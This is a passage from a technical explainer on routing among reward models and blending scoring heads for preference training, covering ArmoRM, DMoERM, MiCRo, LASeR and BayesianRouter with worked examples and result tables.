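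| | Record | Ability score s | Classification output z | Predicted chance of being right | Classification loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 65% | 1.04 |

The record contains two disagreements. Model 1 beat Model 3 and its ability score is 0.3 higher, so the loss is 0.55. Model 2 also beat Model 3, but its score is 0.3 lower than Model 3's, so the loss is 0.85. The Bradley–Terry loss is the average, 0.70. Models 1 and 2 were both right, so the router learns nothing from this pair about which of them is better. The classification losses average 0.58, and the combined loss is 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.82.

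The router would already pick Model 1, which is right. Training still changes the scores, because the router ranks Model 2, which is also right, below Model 3, which is wrong. The update raises the scores of Models 1 and 2, with a larger increase for Model 2, and lowers Model 3's score. This makes the router less likely to choose Model 3 on similar pairs later. If all three models had been right, or all three wrong, the pair would have trained only the classification head.

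In larger pools, pairs that split the reward models evenly would have more influence on the router, because Wu and Lu's loss averages over comparisons and these pairs supply more of them. When k of N models are right, the pair supplies k × (N − k) comparisons. With four models, that is three or four comparisons for any pair on which they disagree. With eight, it is seven if one model disagrees with the rest and 16 if the pool splits evenly.

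The record also doesn't distinguish a narrow miss from a large error. This hardly matters for DPO, which uses only the label on each pair. But GRPO uses the scores, and *AgentOmnia*, a paper from Huawei, argues that accuracy is not enough for choosing a reward model for GRPO. The paper also measures whether a reward model ranks the responses in a group correctly, whether the advantages have the right sign and size, and whether scoring the same attempt repeatedly gives the same result. A router for GRPO would need a record of such measurements, which requires graded groups of responses.

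After the offline stage, a bandit starts from the vectors Eₙ and keeps adjusting them while the policy trains.

### Reading the prompt or the whole pair

Like LASeR, RODOS picks a reward model from the prompt alone, whereas BayesianRouter also uses both responses. A router that uses only the prompt can run before any response exists, so the developer can sort all the training prompts by reward model in advance and load one reward model at a time. Every response to a prompt also goes to the same reward model, which suits GRPO and best-of-n sampling because both compare scores across a group of responses.

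Wu and Lu give the router the whole pair because a reward model's decision depends on the prompt, the responses and how the responses differ. A single maths prompt can produce one pair in which the final answers differ and another in which both answers are correct but one explanation is clearer. A maths-trained reward model may work best for the first pair and a general one for the second. A router given only the prompt has to use the same model for both.

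Giving a router the responses as well as the prompt might hurt its performance when data is limited, because it has more irrelevant detail to overfit. With enough data it shouldn't, in principle, because the router could learn to give the responses no weight. BayesianRouter outperforms LASeR, but that doesn't show that including the responses helps, because the two methods also differ in their bandit algorithm, in whether the router trains beforehand, and in whether it chooses once per batch or once per pair.

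Routing each pair separately can also produce contradictory labels. Suppose the policy writes three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, and two reward models would score them as follows:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths model | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| General model | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The router sends A and B to the maths model, which ranks A higher. It sends the other two pairs to the general model, which ranks B above C and C above A. The labels now form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The maths model ranks all three responses A, B, C, and the general model ranks them B, C, A. Each ranking is consistent, so the cycle comes entirely from switching between the models.

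The effect on DPO follows from its loss. Let r be β times the log of the ratio between a response's new and old probability. The three labels together contribute

−log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − log σ(r(B) − r(C)) − log σ(r(C) − r(A))

The three differences always sum to zero, and the total loss is lowest, at about 2.08, when all of them are zero. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every difference is already zero. Each response wins once and loses once, so the updates cancel exactly and the policy learns nothing from the three labels the developer paid for. Later in training, the same cycle would pull the three values of r back together and weaken what the policy had learned about these responses from other data.

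Such cycles should be rare in Wu and Lu's experiments. They sampled six responses per prompt and formed four of the 15 possible pairs. If they drew the pairs at random, the four would include a closed loop of three or four responses for about 21% of prompts. If every label were a coin flip, a quarter of the three-response loops and an eighth of the four-response loops would become cycles, affecting under 5% of prompts. Reward models that are usually right would produce fewer. The risk grows with the number of pairs labelled per prompt. Labelling all 15 would create 20 three-response loops.

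A developer could avoid the problem by giving the router the prompt and all the sampled responses, then using one reward model for the whole set. The router's choice would still depend on what the policy wrote, and a reward model that scores each response separately can't produce a cycle. But the router could no longer treat a pair with conflicting answers differently from a pair that differs only in clarity.

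## Blending several scoring heads inside one reward model

Sending each pair of responses to a different reward model can produce contradictory labels. A reward model with several scoring heads avoids this if a gate sets the heads' weights from the prompt alone. Head k gives response y to prompt x a score rₖ(x, y), and the gate gives that head a weight gₖ(x). The weights are never negative and sum to one, and the final score is

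R(x, y) = Σ gₖ(x) × rₖ(x, y)

All responses to a prompt get the same weights, so the final scores give a single ranking. Picking one head is the special case in which its weight is 1 and the others are 0. A badly set weight usually does less damage than a wrong pick, because the other heads still contribute to the score.

The heads usually share a backbone, the large network that turns the prompt and response into a vector. Each extra head therefore adds little computation, but no head can use information that the backbone fails to represent. If the heads are linear, their blend for a given prompt is also a single linear head, with coefficients that depend on the prompt. Separate reward models, by contrast, can use quite different networks.

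### ArmoRM and its named objectives

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM in June 2024 from the Bradley–Terry reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained on Llama 3. They froze its backbone and fitted 19 new heads to absolute ratings instead of preference pairs. Many preference datasets begin as ratings, and converting them to pairs discards information, since two responses rated 1 and 5 produce the same label as two rated 2 and 3.

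The ratings came from eight datasets, each with its own objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty or code readability. The researchers rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1 and trained each head to minimise the squared error between its prediction and the rating. No response had ratings for all 19 objectives, so they left the missing ones out of the loss. Helpfulness has two heads, because human annotators rated it in one dataset and GPT-4 rated it in another, using different criteria. Only one head is specifically about safety, while five are about code.

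Most of the heads favoured long responses. To correct this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head's score from each of the others:

r′ₖ = rₖ − λₖ × r(verbosity)

They chose each λₖ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.4 for helpfulness. A long response that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity drops to 0.44, while a short one that scores 0.7 and 0.3 drops to 0.58 and now ranks higher. Each λ is fixed, so a head penalizes length equally whether the prompt requests a detailed report or asks a yes-or-no question. The correction also removes the correlation only on average, and only for text like UltraFeedback's.

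The gate is a small network that takes the backbone's vector for the prompt, which the backbone already computes when processing the response, and outputs 19 weights. To train the gate, the researchers froze everything else and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to the blended score, using preference pairs from ten datasets. Scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, which would limit the Bradley–Terry probability to about 73%, so they also learned a multiplier for the scores, starting from 100. If the heads weren't frozen at this stage, the safety head might stop measuring safety and instead predict which response annotators chose. Freezing the backbone also reduces the computation needed for training, since its vectors can be computed once and stored. Training the heads required only a CPU, and training the gate required a single GPU.

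ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in June 2024, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on the harder chat pairs, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. How much of the gain came from the gate is unknown, because the published comparison has no version that combines the heads with fixed weights, and the new heads also learned from rating data.

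These scores are not comparable with those on RewardBench 2, where a Skywork model of the same size as ArmoRM leads the conventional reward models. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), a separate group from ArmoRM's developers, later tested ArmoRM with simulated users whose preferences were weighted combinations of ten reward models. ArmoRM scored a user's top-ranked response above the bottom-ranked one in about 69% of pairs, while a single-head reward model with 3 billion parameters did so in 92%. The test measures agreement with other reward models, so it is only indirect evidence about agreement with people.

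### Experts for tasks and for capabilities

The qualities that matter differ from task to task. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) selects a single task for each input, then blends scores within that task. It separates tasks because mixing their training data reduced accuracy in a small experiment. A reward model trained only on roleplay was right on 56.7% of roleplay pairs, compared with 52.0% for one trained on roleplay, chitchat and text creation together. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. The effect may not be general, since these models had 1.8 billion parameters and accuracies close to chance, and Malik and colleagues found that merging two preference datasets improved a reward model's average score.

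In DMoERM, a small classifier trained on task labels sends each input to one of five reward models, which cover text creation, roleplay, factual questions, questions of opinion, and chitchat. Each reward model contains five or six experts, one for each capability that matters in its task. For roleplay, these capabilities include empathy and conversational sense.

Quan trained each task's model in three stages. The first trained the whole network on 60% of the human-labelled data for that task. The second trained a separate adapter for each capability, using labels from Ernie Bot, a commercial language model that compared the responses on that capability alone. Quan requested each comparison twice, with the responses in swapped order, and discarded the pairs on which the answers differed. The third stage used the remaining 40% of the human labels to train a small network that turns the experts'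 vectors into one score. This network serves as a gate but doesn't give each expert an explicit weight. Because it combines vectors instead of finished scores, it can also learn how capabilities interact.

For roleplay, accuracy on human labels rose from 56% after the first stage to 68% after the last. Across the tasks, DMoERM scored 6 to 8 percentage points higher than a single reward model, three kinds of ensemble, and GPT-4 as a judge. A version without the outer router came second, so routing by task was not the main source of the gain.

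Quan describes the improvement as needing no additional training data, but Ernie Bot's labels are additional supervision that the single reward model and the ensembles didn't have. Some of the 12-point rise may come from copying a stronger model's judgement. A single reward model trained on the same capability labels would have been a fairer comparison.

Quan also used the roleplay model for best-of-n sampling, with a larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. The ensembles' selections started to worsen as n grew, while DMoERM's stayed stable beyond 8,000 samples. The larger model was trained on the same task data, so it may share some of DMoERM's errors. Training DMoERM for one task took about 80 GPU-hours, eight times as many as an ordinary reward model of that size. DMoERM also takes more compute to run than ArmoRM, because each adapter changes layers throughout the backbone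 and so needs its own pass.

### Learning experts from ordinary preference pairs

ArmoRM and DMoERM both need someone to name the qualities and label them. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, learned the experts from ordinary preference pairs instead. They assume that each label comes from one of K hidden groups of people, each with its own reward function, and that the mix of groups depends on the prompt. The probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ is then a weighted average of K Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the loss for each pair is

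L = −log Σ gₖ(x) × σ( rₖ(x, y⁺) − rₖ(x, y⁻) )

The case for a mixture rests partly on a proof by Shen and colleagues that when groups disagree, a single Bradley–Terry model has a loss that more capacity can't remove. Their lower bound on this loss rises with the variance between the groups' preferences. But extra heads don't necessarily bring the loss below that bound. Suppose two equal-sized groups compare A and B, and one chooses A 90% of the time while the other chooses it 10% of the time. Without knowing the group, the best prediction is a 50% chance of A, which gives an average loss of 0.69. Knowing the group would lower the loss to 0.33, but a mixture whose gate sees only the prompt still has to predict 50%.

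MiCRo therefore has a second stage, in which the gate also sees context such as an instruction from the user or facts about them. The experts stay fixed, and a small set of new preference pairs adjusts the gate through Hedge, an algorithm that shifts weight towards whichever experts predicted well:

new gₖ ∝ old gₖ × exp(−lossₖ / τ)

Suppose two experts start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the user's choice. With τ = 1, their new weights are two-thirds and one-third. With τ = 0.001, the value that Wang, Mu and colleagues later used, almost all the weight moves to the better expert after one pair. The gate then learns to predict these new weights from the prompt and context, so it can generalise to other prompts.

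### When the loss and the score disagree

The mixture loss averages probabilities, but ranking a set of responses needs one score for each. Wang, Mu and colleagues use the weighted average from the start of this section for that purpose. The two calculations can favour different responses, as in this invented case:

| | Weight | Score of A minus score of B | Probability that A is better | Weight × probability | Weight × score difference |
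| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.19 | −0.7 |
| Expert 2 | 0.3 | +4 | 0.98 | 0.29 | +1.2 |
| Total | | | | 0.48 | +0.5 |

The mixture gives A a 48% chance of being preferred, which favours B, but the average score ranks A higher.

A probability can't exceed 1, so if Expert 2's score difference grew from 4 to 40, the mixture probability would rise by only about half a percentage point, while the average difference would rise from 0.5 to 11.3. The loss therefore does little to stop a confident expert's scores from growing, and those scores can then dominate the ranking.

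A mixture of probabilities can also represent preferences that no single score can. If three equal groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The mixture can fit all three majorities, but averaging the scores forces the responses into one order. For online DPO, a developer could use the mixture probability directly and accept an occasional cycle, but best-of-n sampling and GRPO need the scores.

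ArmoRM has no such mismatch, because its gate trains on the blended score. The mixture loss, however, has the advantage of treating each expert separately. If people preferred A in the example above, Expert 1 supplied 39% of the probability the mixture gave to A, and Expert 2 supplied 61%. Training moves the gate's weights from 0.7 and 0.3 towards these shares. Each expert's correction is its share multiplied by the difference between 1 and the probability it gave to A, which is about 0.29 for Expert 1 and 0.01 for Expert 2. Nearly all the correction therefore goes to the expert that was wrong. A loss on the blended score would have split the correction 70 to 30, in line with the weights.

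### Collapse, near-copies and the regularisers

The same rule can make a mixture collapse. An expert with more weight tends to get larger corrections, so it improves faster and gets even more weight. The others hardly train, and the model ends up with one working expert. A mixture can also fail in the opposite way, with nearly equal weights on every prompt and experts that all learn roughly the same thing.

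MiCRo adds a regulariser to the loss to guard against collapse. This term is lowest when the experts' weights are equal. With two experts, it is −0.69 for equal weights and 0 when one expert has all the weight, and Shen and colleagues multiply it by 0.5. Wang, Mu and colleagues later found that MiCRo's weights before any adaptation were almost exactly equal on every prompt, so the gate was hardly routing.

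Wang, Mu and colleagues used three regularisers:

- Sparsity pushes the weights for each prompt towards a few experts by lowering their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread.
- Balance raises the entropy of the average weights across a batch, so that every expert gets some of the prompts.
- Diversity penalises correlation between the experts' score differences, so that they judge pairs differently.

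Weights can be sparse for each prompt and still balanced across prompts. If two experts have weights of 1 and 0 on one prompt and 0 and 1 on the next, each prompt uses only one expert, but both experts have an average weight of 0.5.

The researchers tested combinations of the three on questions and answers from Reddit, sorted into academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics. They trained five experts on a frozen 3-billion-parameter backbone and never gave the model the topic labels. Entropy in the table runs from 0, when one expert has all the weight, to 1, when the weights are equal. Specialisation is how many percentage points better experts do than the average expert on the topic they are mainly used for.

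| Regularisers | Entropy for each prompt | Entropy of the average weights | Correlation between experts | Specialisation | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.56 | −1.0 | 70.7% |
| Sparsity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | −0.6 | 70.2% |
| Balance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | −0.3 | 71.2% |
| Diversity | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 71.1% |
| Sparsity and balance | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.1 | 71.4% |
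| All three | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.8 | 69.6% |

Without regularisers, the weights were nearly equal and the experts did not specialise. The researchers added random noise to the gate in every run, which may have helped prevent a collapse onto one expert in this case. Sparsity alone and diversity alone both led to such a collapse. Sparsity with balance divided the prompts among the experts, but the experts were near copies of one another, so it hardly mattered which one the gate chose. Only all three regularisers together produced experts that were clearly better on their own topics. Each row is a single run on 1,497 test pairs, so differences of about a point in accuracy mean little.

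### What the experts add to accuracy

Specialised experts did not make the reward model more accurate overall. Wang, Mu and colleagues compared a single head with three mixtures on several datasets and backbones:

| Training data and backbone | Single head | Mixture without regularisers | MiCRo | Mixture with all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit questions, 3 billion parameters | 70.7% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
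| Preference-700K, 3 billion | 83.5% | 84.8% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Preference-700K, 8 billion | 82.0% | 82.6% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| LMArena, 3 billion | 64.6% | 61.1% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

The mixtures gained at most 2.2 points over the single head, and on LMArena they lost at least 3.4. The largest gain, on the Reddit questions, came from a mixture whose weights were nearly equal on every prompt, so the gain is probably due more to averaging several heads than to routing.

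The Reddit experiment also lets us compare blending experts with picking one. In one run with all three regularisers, the best single expert was right on 67.5% of pairs. Choosing the best expert for each topic in hindsight would have given 68.9%, and the gate's blend reached 69.6%. An ordinary single-head reward model scored higher than all of these, at 70.5%. One expert was the most accurate on three of the four topics, which left little for any router to gain. The gate also gave that expert only 24% of the weight on academic questions, even though that expert was the most accurate there.

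Specialisation helped more when the researchers adapted the reward model to a particular preference. They used RPR, a dataset in which the better response depends on the quality a user cares about, such as scientific rigour or humour. For each of seven qualities, they updated only the gate, using 50 examples. The mixture with all three regularisers rose from 46.3% to 72.1%, while the one without them rose from 43.9% to 53.5%. But this advantage depended heavily on the training data. When the experts were trained on LMArena data, the two mixtures reached 79.2% and 78.7%, and a set of 20 reward models with adjustable weights reached 80.0%.

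The researchers also trained policies on two of the adapted reward models. For creativity, a language-model judge preferred the resulting policy's responses on 53.0% of 200 prompts, compared with 45.5% for a policy trained on the unadapted reward model, but this 15-prompt gap could easily be due to chance.

### Which expert decided a comparison

Developers often interpret a mixture by looking at the prompts on which the gate gives each expert the most weight. They might then describe an expert as "asks for legal advice". This description tells developers where the model uses the expert. But the gate takes only the prompt as input, so its weights are the same for good and bad responses and can't show what the expert rewards.

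In *Beyond Routing Weights* (August 2026), Wang, Mu and colleagues propose a measure called contribution contrast:

cₖ = gₖ(x) × [ rₖ(x, y⁺) − rₖ(x, y⁻) ]

The contributions add up to the difference between the two final scores. The sign of each contribution shows which response the expert scored higher, and its size shows how much the expert affected the comparison. In the earlier example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the contributions were −0.7 and +1.2, so the expert with the smaller weight determined which response ranked higher.

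To describe an expert, the researchers took the ten pairs on which its contribution was largest and asked a language model what they had in common, so the descriptions cover the responses as well as the prompts. On legal questions, one expert favoured answers that cited statutes and gave practical steps. Another favoured blunt, sardonic humour over polite replies. The researchers also applied the three regularisers to the contributions instead of the gate's weights.

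They then compared three ways to choose an expert's most representative examples, using the same 20-expert model and the Reddit data:

| Examples ranked by | Expert agrees with the final ranking | Removing the expert reverses the ranking | Expert matches the human label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% |
| Expert's score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% |

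The high agreement for contributions is partly due to how they are defined. They sum to the final score difference, so an expert with an unusually large contribution will tend to favor the higher-scoring response. Removing the expert is a more direct test of its influence, and the three methods had almost the same results on that test. Even on the examples with the largest contributions, removing the expert left the ranking unchanged more than 90% of the time. A large contribution often occurs where other experts favor the same response, so many comparisons have no single deciding expert.

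The results without regularisers confirm that agreement is a poor guide to an expert's effect on the ranking. Experts agreed with the final ranking on 99.8% of their top examples, but removing one reversed the ranking on only 0.02%, because the experts had learned nearly the same thing. With sparsity and diversity but no balance, removing an expert never reversed the ranking. Human annotators found the contribution-based descriptions clearer than those from other methods, but the change in training reduced accuracy somewhat. On the Reddit data, the new model scored 68.6%, compared with 70.4% for the version that regularised the gate's weights.

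### The same mixture inside the policy

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) applies the mixture to the policy, so several expert policies write the responses and no separate reward model is needed. For each preference pair, the method estimates each expert's share of responsibility for the human's choice, like the 39% and 61% shares of Experts 1 and 2 above. It then trains each expert with a DPO loss weighted by its share. In Mix-DPO, the experts' weights are the same for every prompt and equal their average shares. In MoE-DPO, a gate learns to predict the shares from the prompt and, optionally, information about the user. With a single expert, the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

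## Choosing reward models with a bandit during training

A router trained in advance learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, but during online DPO the policy's responses drift away from those in the set. A reward model that was reliable on the original pairs may be less reliable on the new responses. A developer can instead keep training the router alongside the policy, using the outcomes of the router's own choices.

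### Why this is a bandit problem

At each step, the router picks a reward model, which labels the policy's responses, and the policy trains on those labels. The router then receives a number called the bandit reward, which reflects how that training went and is separate from the scores that reward models give to responses. It gets no information about what would have happened with another reward model, because the others never ran. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler learns about a machine's payouts only by playing it. The router has to divide its choices between the reward model that has produced the best bandit rewards so far (exploitation) and others that may turn out to be better (exploration).

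*Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026), which covers routing among language models, describes a simple solution, Thompson sampling. The router counts each model's right and wrong answers. For each new query, it uses these counts to draw a random but plausible success rate for every model, then picks the model with the highest draw. The draws for a rarely used model vary widely, so the router still picks it occasionally.

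This version pools all the queries, so it learns only each model's overall accuracy. With the hypothetical maths and story models from earlier, the router would settle on the maths model even for stories. A contextual bandit also receives a description of each input, called the context, so it can learn which models suit which inputs.

Policy training differs from the standard contextual bandit problem in two ways. The developer isn't told whether a label was right, so they have to use another quantity as the bandit reward. Contextual bandit algorithms also usually assume that inputs don't depend on earlier choices. In policy training they do, because the labels change the policy that generates the next batch.

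### How LASeR chooses a reward model

Nguyen and colleagues presented LASeR at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. For each batch of 16 prompts, it goes through five steps:

1. The policy converts each prompt into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and LASeR averages the 16 vectors. The average, c, is the context.
2. LASeR uses c to estimate the bandit reward it would get from each reward model, and picks one model for the whole batch.
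3. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt and the chosen reward model scores them. LASeR draws ten pairs per prompt at random and uses the scores to label the better response in each.
4. The policy trains on the 160 labelled pairs with the DPO loss. For reasoning tasks, the loss has a second term, the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response divided by its length.
5. The bandit receives the negative of the training loss as its bandit reward and updates its estimates.

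The choice in step 2 uses LinUCB, an algorithm that dates from 2010 and was first applied to news recommendation. It gives each reward model k the value

value of k = c · θₖ + α √(cᵀ Aₖ⁻¹ c)

and picks the highest. The first part is the predicted bandit reward, a weighted sum of the numbers in the context. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty, and α sets its size. The matrix Aₖ accumulates the contexts in which LASeR has used model k, the vector bₖ accumulates the same contexts multiplied by the bandit rewards that followed, and θₖ = Aₖ⁻¹bₖ. After a choice that earned bandit reward r, the update for the chosen model is

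Aₖ ← Aₖ + ccᵀ and bₖ ← bₖ + r c

The other models' estimates do not change. LASeR keeps r between 0 and 1 by comparing each negative loss with earlier ones. Values below the 20th percentile become 0, values above the 80th become 1, and those in between are scaled linearly.

To see how the bonus works, suppose the context is always the single number 1, α is 1, every A starts at 1, and every b starts at 0.

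| | Times chosen | Average bandit reward | Predicted reward | Bonus | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.875 |

LinUCB picks Model 2, although Model 1 has done better so far. If Model 2 receives a reward of 0.5 again, its value falls to 0.847 and Model 1 then has the highest value. When the context contains thousands of numbers, the bonus also depends on the kind of input, so a reward model that LASeR has used on many maths batches still has a large bonus for fiction.

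Nguyen and colleagues describe LASeR as selecting a reward model for each instance, but in their experiments all 16 prompts in a batch share one. A batch of eight maths problems and eight stories has a context halfway between the two, and there may be no reward model that suits both. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the researchers avoided this problem by using a ready-made classifier to fill each batch from one category: creative writing, analysis, coding, factual questions or maths. This made the bandit's task easier, because it only had to learn which reward model suits each of five kinds of batch. The reasoning datasets had no such categories, so the researchers shuffled them. They report that batches of a single prompt gave similar results but made training much less efficient.

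On WildChat, LASeR's choice of reward model varied with the prompt category. It chose Qwen for about half of the maths prompts, but on creative prompts it chose OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen. These choices match the models' strengths on RewardBench, which the bandit had no access to.

### How BayesianRouter chooses for each pair

BayesianRouter makes a separate choice for every preference pair, and each batch has 64 of them (four for each of 16 prompts). Its context is the vector h that the offline router's encoder computes from the prompt and both responses. Wu and Lu assume that the bandit reward from reward model n is

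r = wₙ · h + noise

The router doesn't know the weights wₙ, so it keeps a Gaussian belief about them, with a mean μₙ and a precision matrix Pₙ. Precision is the inverse of variance, so it grows as the router becomes more certain. For each pair, Thompson sampling draws one set of weights from every model's belief, multiplies each by h, and picks the model with the highest result. After the batch, the router updates the belief about each model using only the pairs that this model labelled:

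new Pₙ = old Pₙ + (sum of hhᵀ) / σ²

new μₙ = (new Pₙ)⁻¹ × [ old Pₙ × old μₙ + (sum of r h) / σ² ]

Wu and Lu set the noise variance σ² to 1. If the belief also starts with zero mean and a variance of 1, Pₙ equals LinUCB's Aₖ and μₙ equals θₖ. LinUCB and Thompson sampling then make the same predictions from the same data and differ only in how they explore. LinUCB adds a fixed bonus, so it repeats its choice for a given context until an update changes the values, while Thompson sampling can vary its choice between updates.

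For example, take two reward models in one dimension, with h = 1 and starting variances of 1. After 99 observations, the first has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After ten observations, the second has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The second model has the higher draw about 38% of the time. If its mean is still 0.5 after 99 observations, that falls to 24%.

Wu and Lu chose Thompson sampling because, in their trials, LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. They suggest that LinUCB had too few observations of each model and that the contexts were too similar. LinUCB doesn't always settle on one model. In LASeR, it chose a variety of reward models on WildChat, although grouping the batches by category would have made the contexts less similar.

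BayesianRouter also takes its bandit reward from the DPO loss. It subtracts each pair's loss from the average loss in the batch, then rescales the result to between 0 and 1 using the same percentiles as LASeR. Subtracting the average corrects for a difficult batch but not for a difficult pair, so a reward model that is assigned harder pairs will look worse than it is.

### Starting from the offline scores

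A bandit that starts with no information wastes early batches on unsuitable reward models. BayesianRouter reduces this waste by using the vectors Eₙ from its offline stage as the starting means. Wu and Lu gave these means a prior variance of 0.02, compared with 1 when the bandit starts from zero.

The variance determines how quickly new evidence replaces the starting belief. In one dimension with h = 1, a prior variance of v counts as much as 1/v earlier observations. Suppose the starting mean is 0 and ten observations each give a bandit reward of 1. The new mean is 10 / (50 + 10) = 0.17 if v = 0.02, and 10 / (1 + 10) = 0.91 if v = 1. With v = 0.02, the offline scores count as much as 50 observations, which is substantial early on but small after thousands of pairs.

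Wu and Lu justify the transfer by noting that both stages score a reward model by multiplying h by a vector. But the offline Bradley–Terry head fixes only the differences between the models' scores, while the online stage predicts an absolute number between 0 and 1. The offline head could give two reward models scores of 2.3 and 2.0, or −0.7 and −1.0, and fit the labelled data equally well, but these starting points lead to different behaviour online.

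Suppose both models earn an average bandit reward of 0.5, and the router begins with the first. If the first model's score starts at 2.3 and the untried model's at 2.0, ten observations lower the first score to 2.0, and the router begins to explore. If the scores start at −0.7 and −1.0, the same ten observations raise the first score to −0.5. The first model's lead grows from 0.3 to 0.5, and the router keeps using it. An arbitrary constant from the offline stage can thus determine how much the router explores. A developer could remove this effect by shifting and rescaling the offline scores to match typical bandit rewards.

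The transfer still worked better than an alternative Wu and Lu tried, a weighted average of the preferences of the offline router and an untrained bandit. With the best of three weights, this alternative scored 61.12% on AlpacaEval-2, a test of general instruction following, while BayesianRouter scored 63.23%.

### What a low loss means

Both methods favour reward models whose labels give the policy a low DPO loss. The loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where the margin m measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred response, relative to the reference model. Suppose β is 1 and the policy has moved towards response A by a margin of 1. A reward model that prefers A produces a loss of 0.31, and one that prefers B produces a loss of 1.31. These losses don't depend on which response is actually better, so a low loss shows only that the labels were easy to learn. For example, if the policy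 has learned to favour confident wrong answers, a reward model that also favours them earns a higher bandit reward than one that doesn't.

Nguyen and colleagues reply that DPO usually starts from a fine-tuned model that can already rank many responses correctly. As evidence, they found that Llama-3-8B gave the better response in RewardBench a higher probability than the worse one in most cases, although the differences clustered near zero.

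This reply doesn't fit the DPO loss well, because the loss ignores the starting policy's ranking. LASeR uses the policy from the previous iteration as the reference model. At the start of each iteration, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is 0.69 whichever response the reward model prefers. Later margins come from the labels used during that iteration, so a reward model gets a higher bandit reward if it agrees with the models chosen before it. LASeR computes the loss after each update, so labels that reinforce one another within a batch also raise the bandit reward slightly. The starting policy's ranking matters only through the extra term for reasoning tasks, which is lower when the policy assigns the preferred response a high probability.

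Agreement with earlier labels can still indicate accuracy. Suppose the policy has moved towards the better response on 70% of pairs and towards the worse one on the rest, always by a margin of 1. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs, with errors unrelated to the policy's, agrees with the policy on 66% of them and has an average loss of 0.65. One that is right on 70% agrees on 58% and averages 0.73, so the bandit correctly favours the more accurate model. But if the 70% model makes exactly the same mistakes as the policy, it agrees on every pair and its average loss falls to 0.31, so the bandit favours it instead. A shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, could make their mistakes overlap. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the bandit might wrongly favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy.

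In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Wu and Lu acknowledge that the loss may favour "easy" reward models that agree with a flawed policy. They argue that such a model can keep its loss low only on a narrow range of text, so its loss rises as the router tries other reward models and the policy's writing changes. They add that good reward models are consistent, which makes their labels easier to learn over time. Consistency separates a good reward model from a noisy one but not from a biased one, since a rule like "prefer the longer answer" is perfectly consistent and very easy to learn.

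### Tests with noisy reward models

Nguyen and colleagues tested LASeR with unreliable rewards. In one experiment, they added random noise to the reward models' scores and compared LASeR with a baseline that cycles through the models in a fixed order. At a noise level of 0.3, LASeR's accuracy fell by 0.55 points and the baseline's by 1.6. In another experiment, they replaced the reward models with automatic measures of reasoning quality and added measures that correlate poorly with human judgement. LASeR lost 0.13 points on GSM8K, while the baseline lost 2.15.

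The loss should detect random noise well, because a policy can't learn labels that follow no pattern. The first experiment therefore tests the fault the method is best equipped to handle. Irrelevant measures are a harder test, since some may follow a pattern the policy could learn. Neither experiment includes a reward model that shares the policy's bias.

The researchers also tried basing the bandit's reward on the true answers instead of the loss. The reward was positive when only the preferred response had the right final answer, negative when only the other response did, and zero otherwise. Average accuracy on three reasoning datasets was 73.87%, compared with 76.32% when the bandit used the loss. They conclude that the loss is the better signal. But the bandit using true answers also did worse than choosing reward models at random, which scored 74.74%. This is hard to explain if LASeR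 succeeds by finding the reward models with the most accurate labels. The true-answer signal may have been too coarse, since it is zero whenever both responses are right or both are wrong.

### LASeR's results

The main experiments trained Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA (questions that test commonsense reasoning), GSM8K and MMLU. The pool was Zephyr, Qwen, Eurus and OLMo.

| Source of the labels | Average accuracy |
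| --- | --- |
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 71.83% |
| Average of all four reward models' scores | 73.65% |
| Classifier trained on RewardBench | 74.60% |
| Random reward model for each batch | 74.74% |
| Zephyr, the leaderboard's best of the four | 74.87% |
| Qwen | 75.13% |
| Agreement ensemble | 75.41% |
| LASeR | 76.32% |

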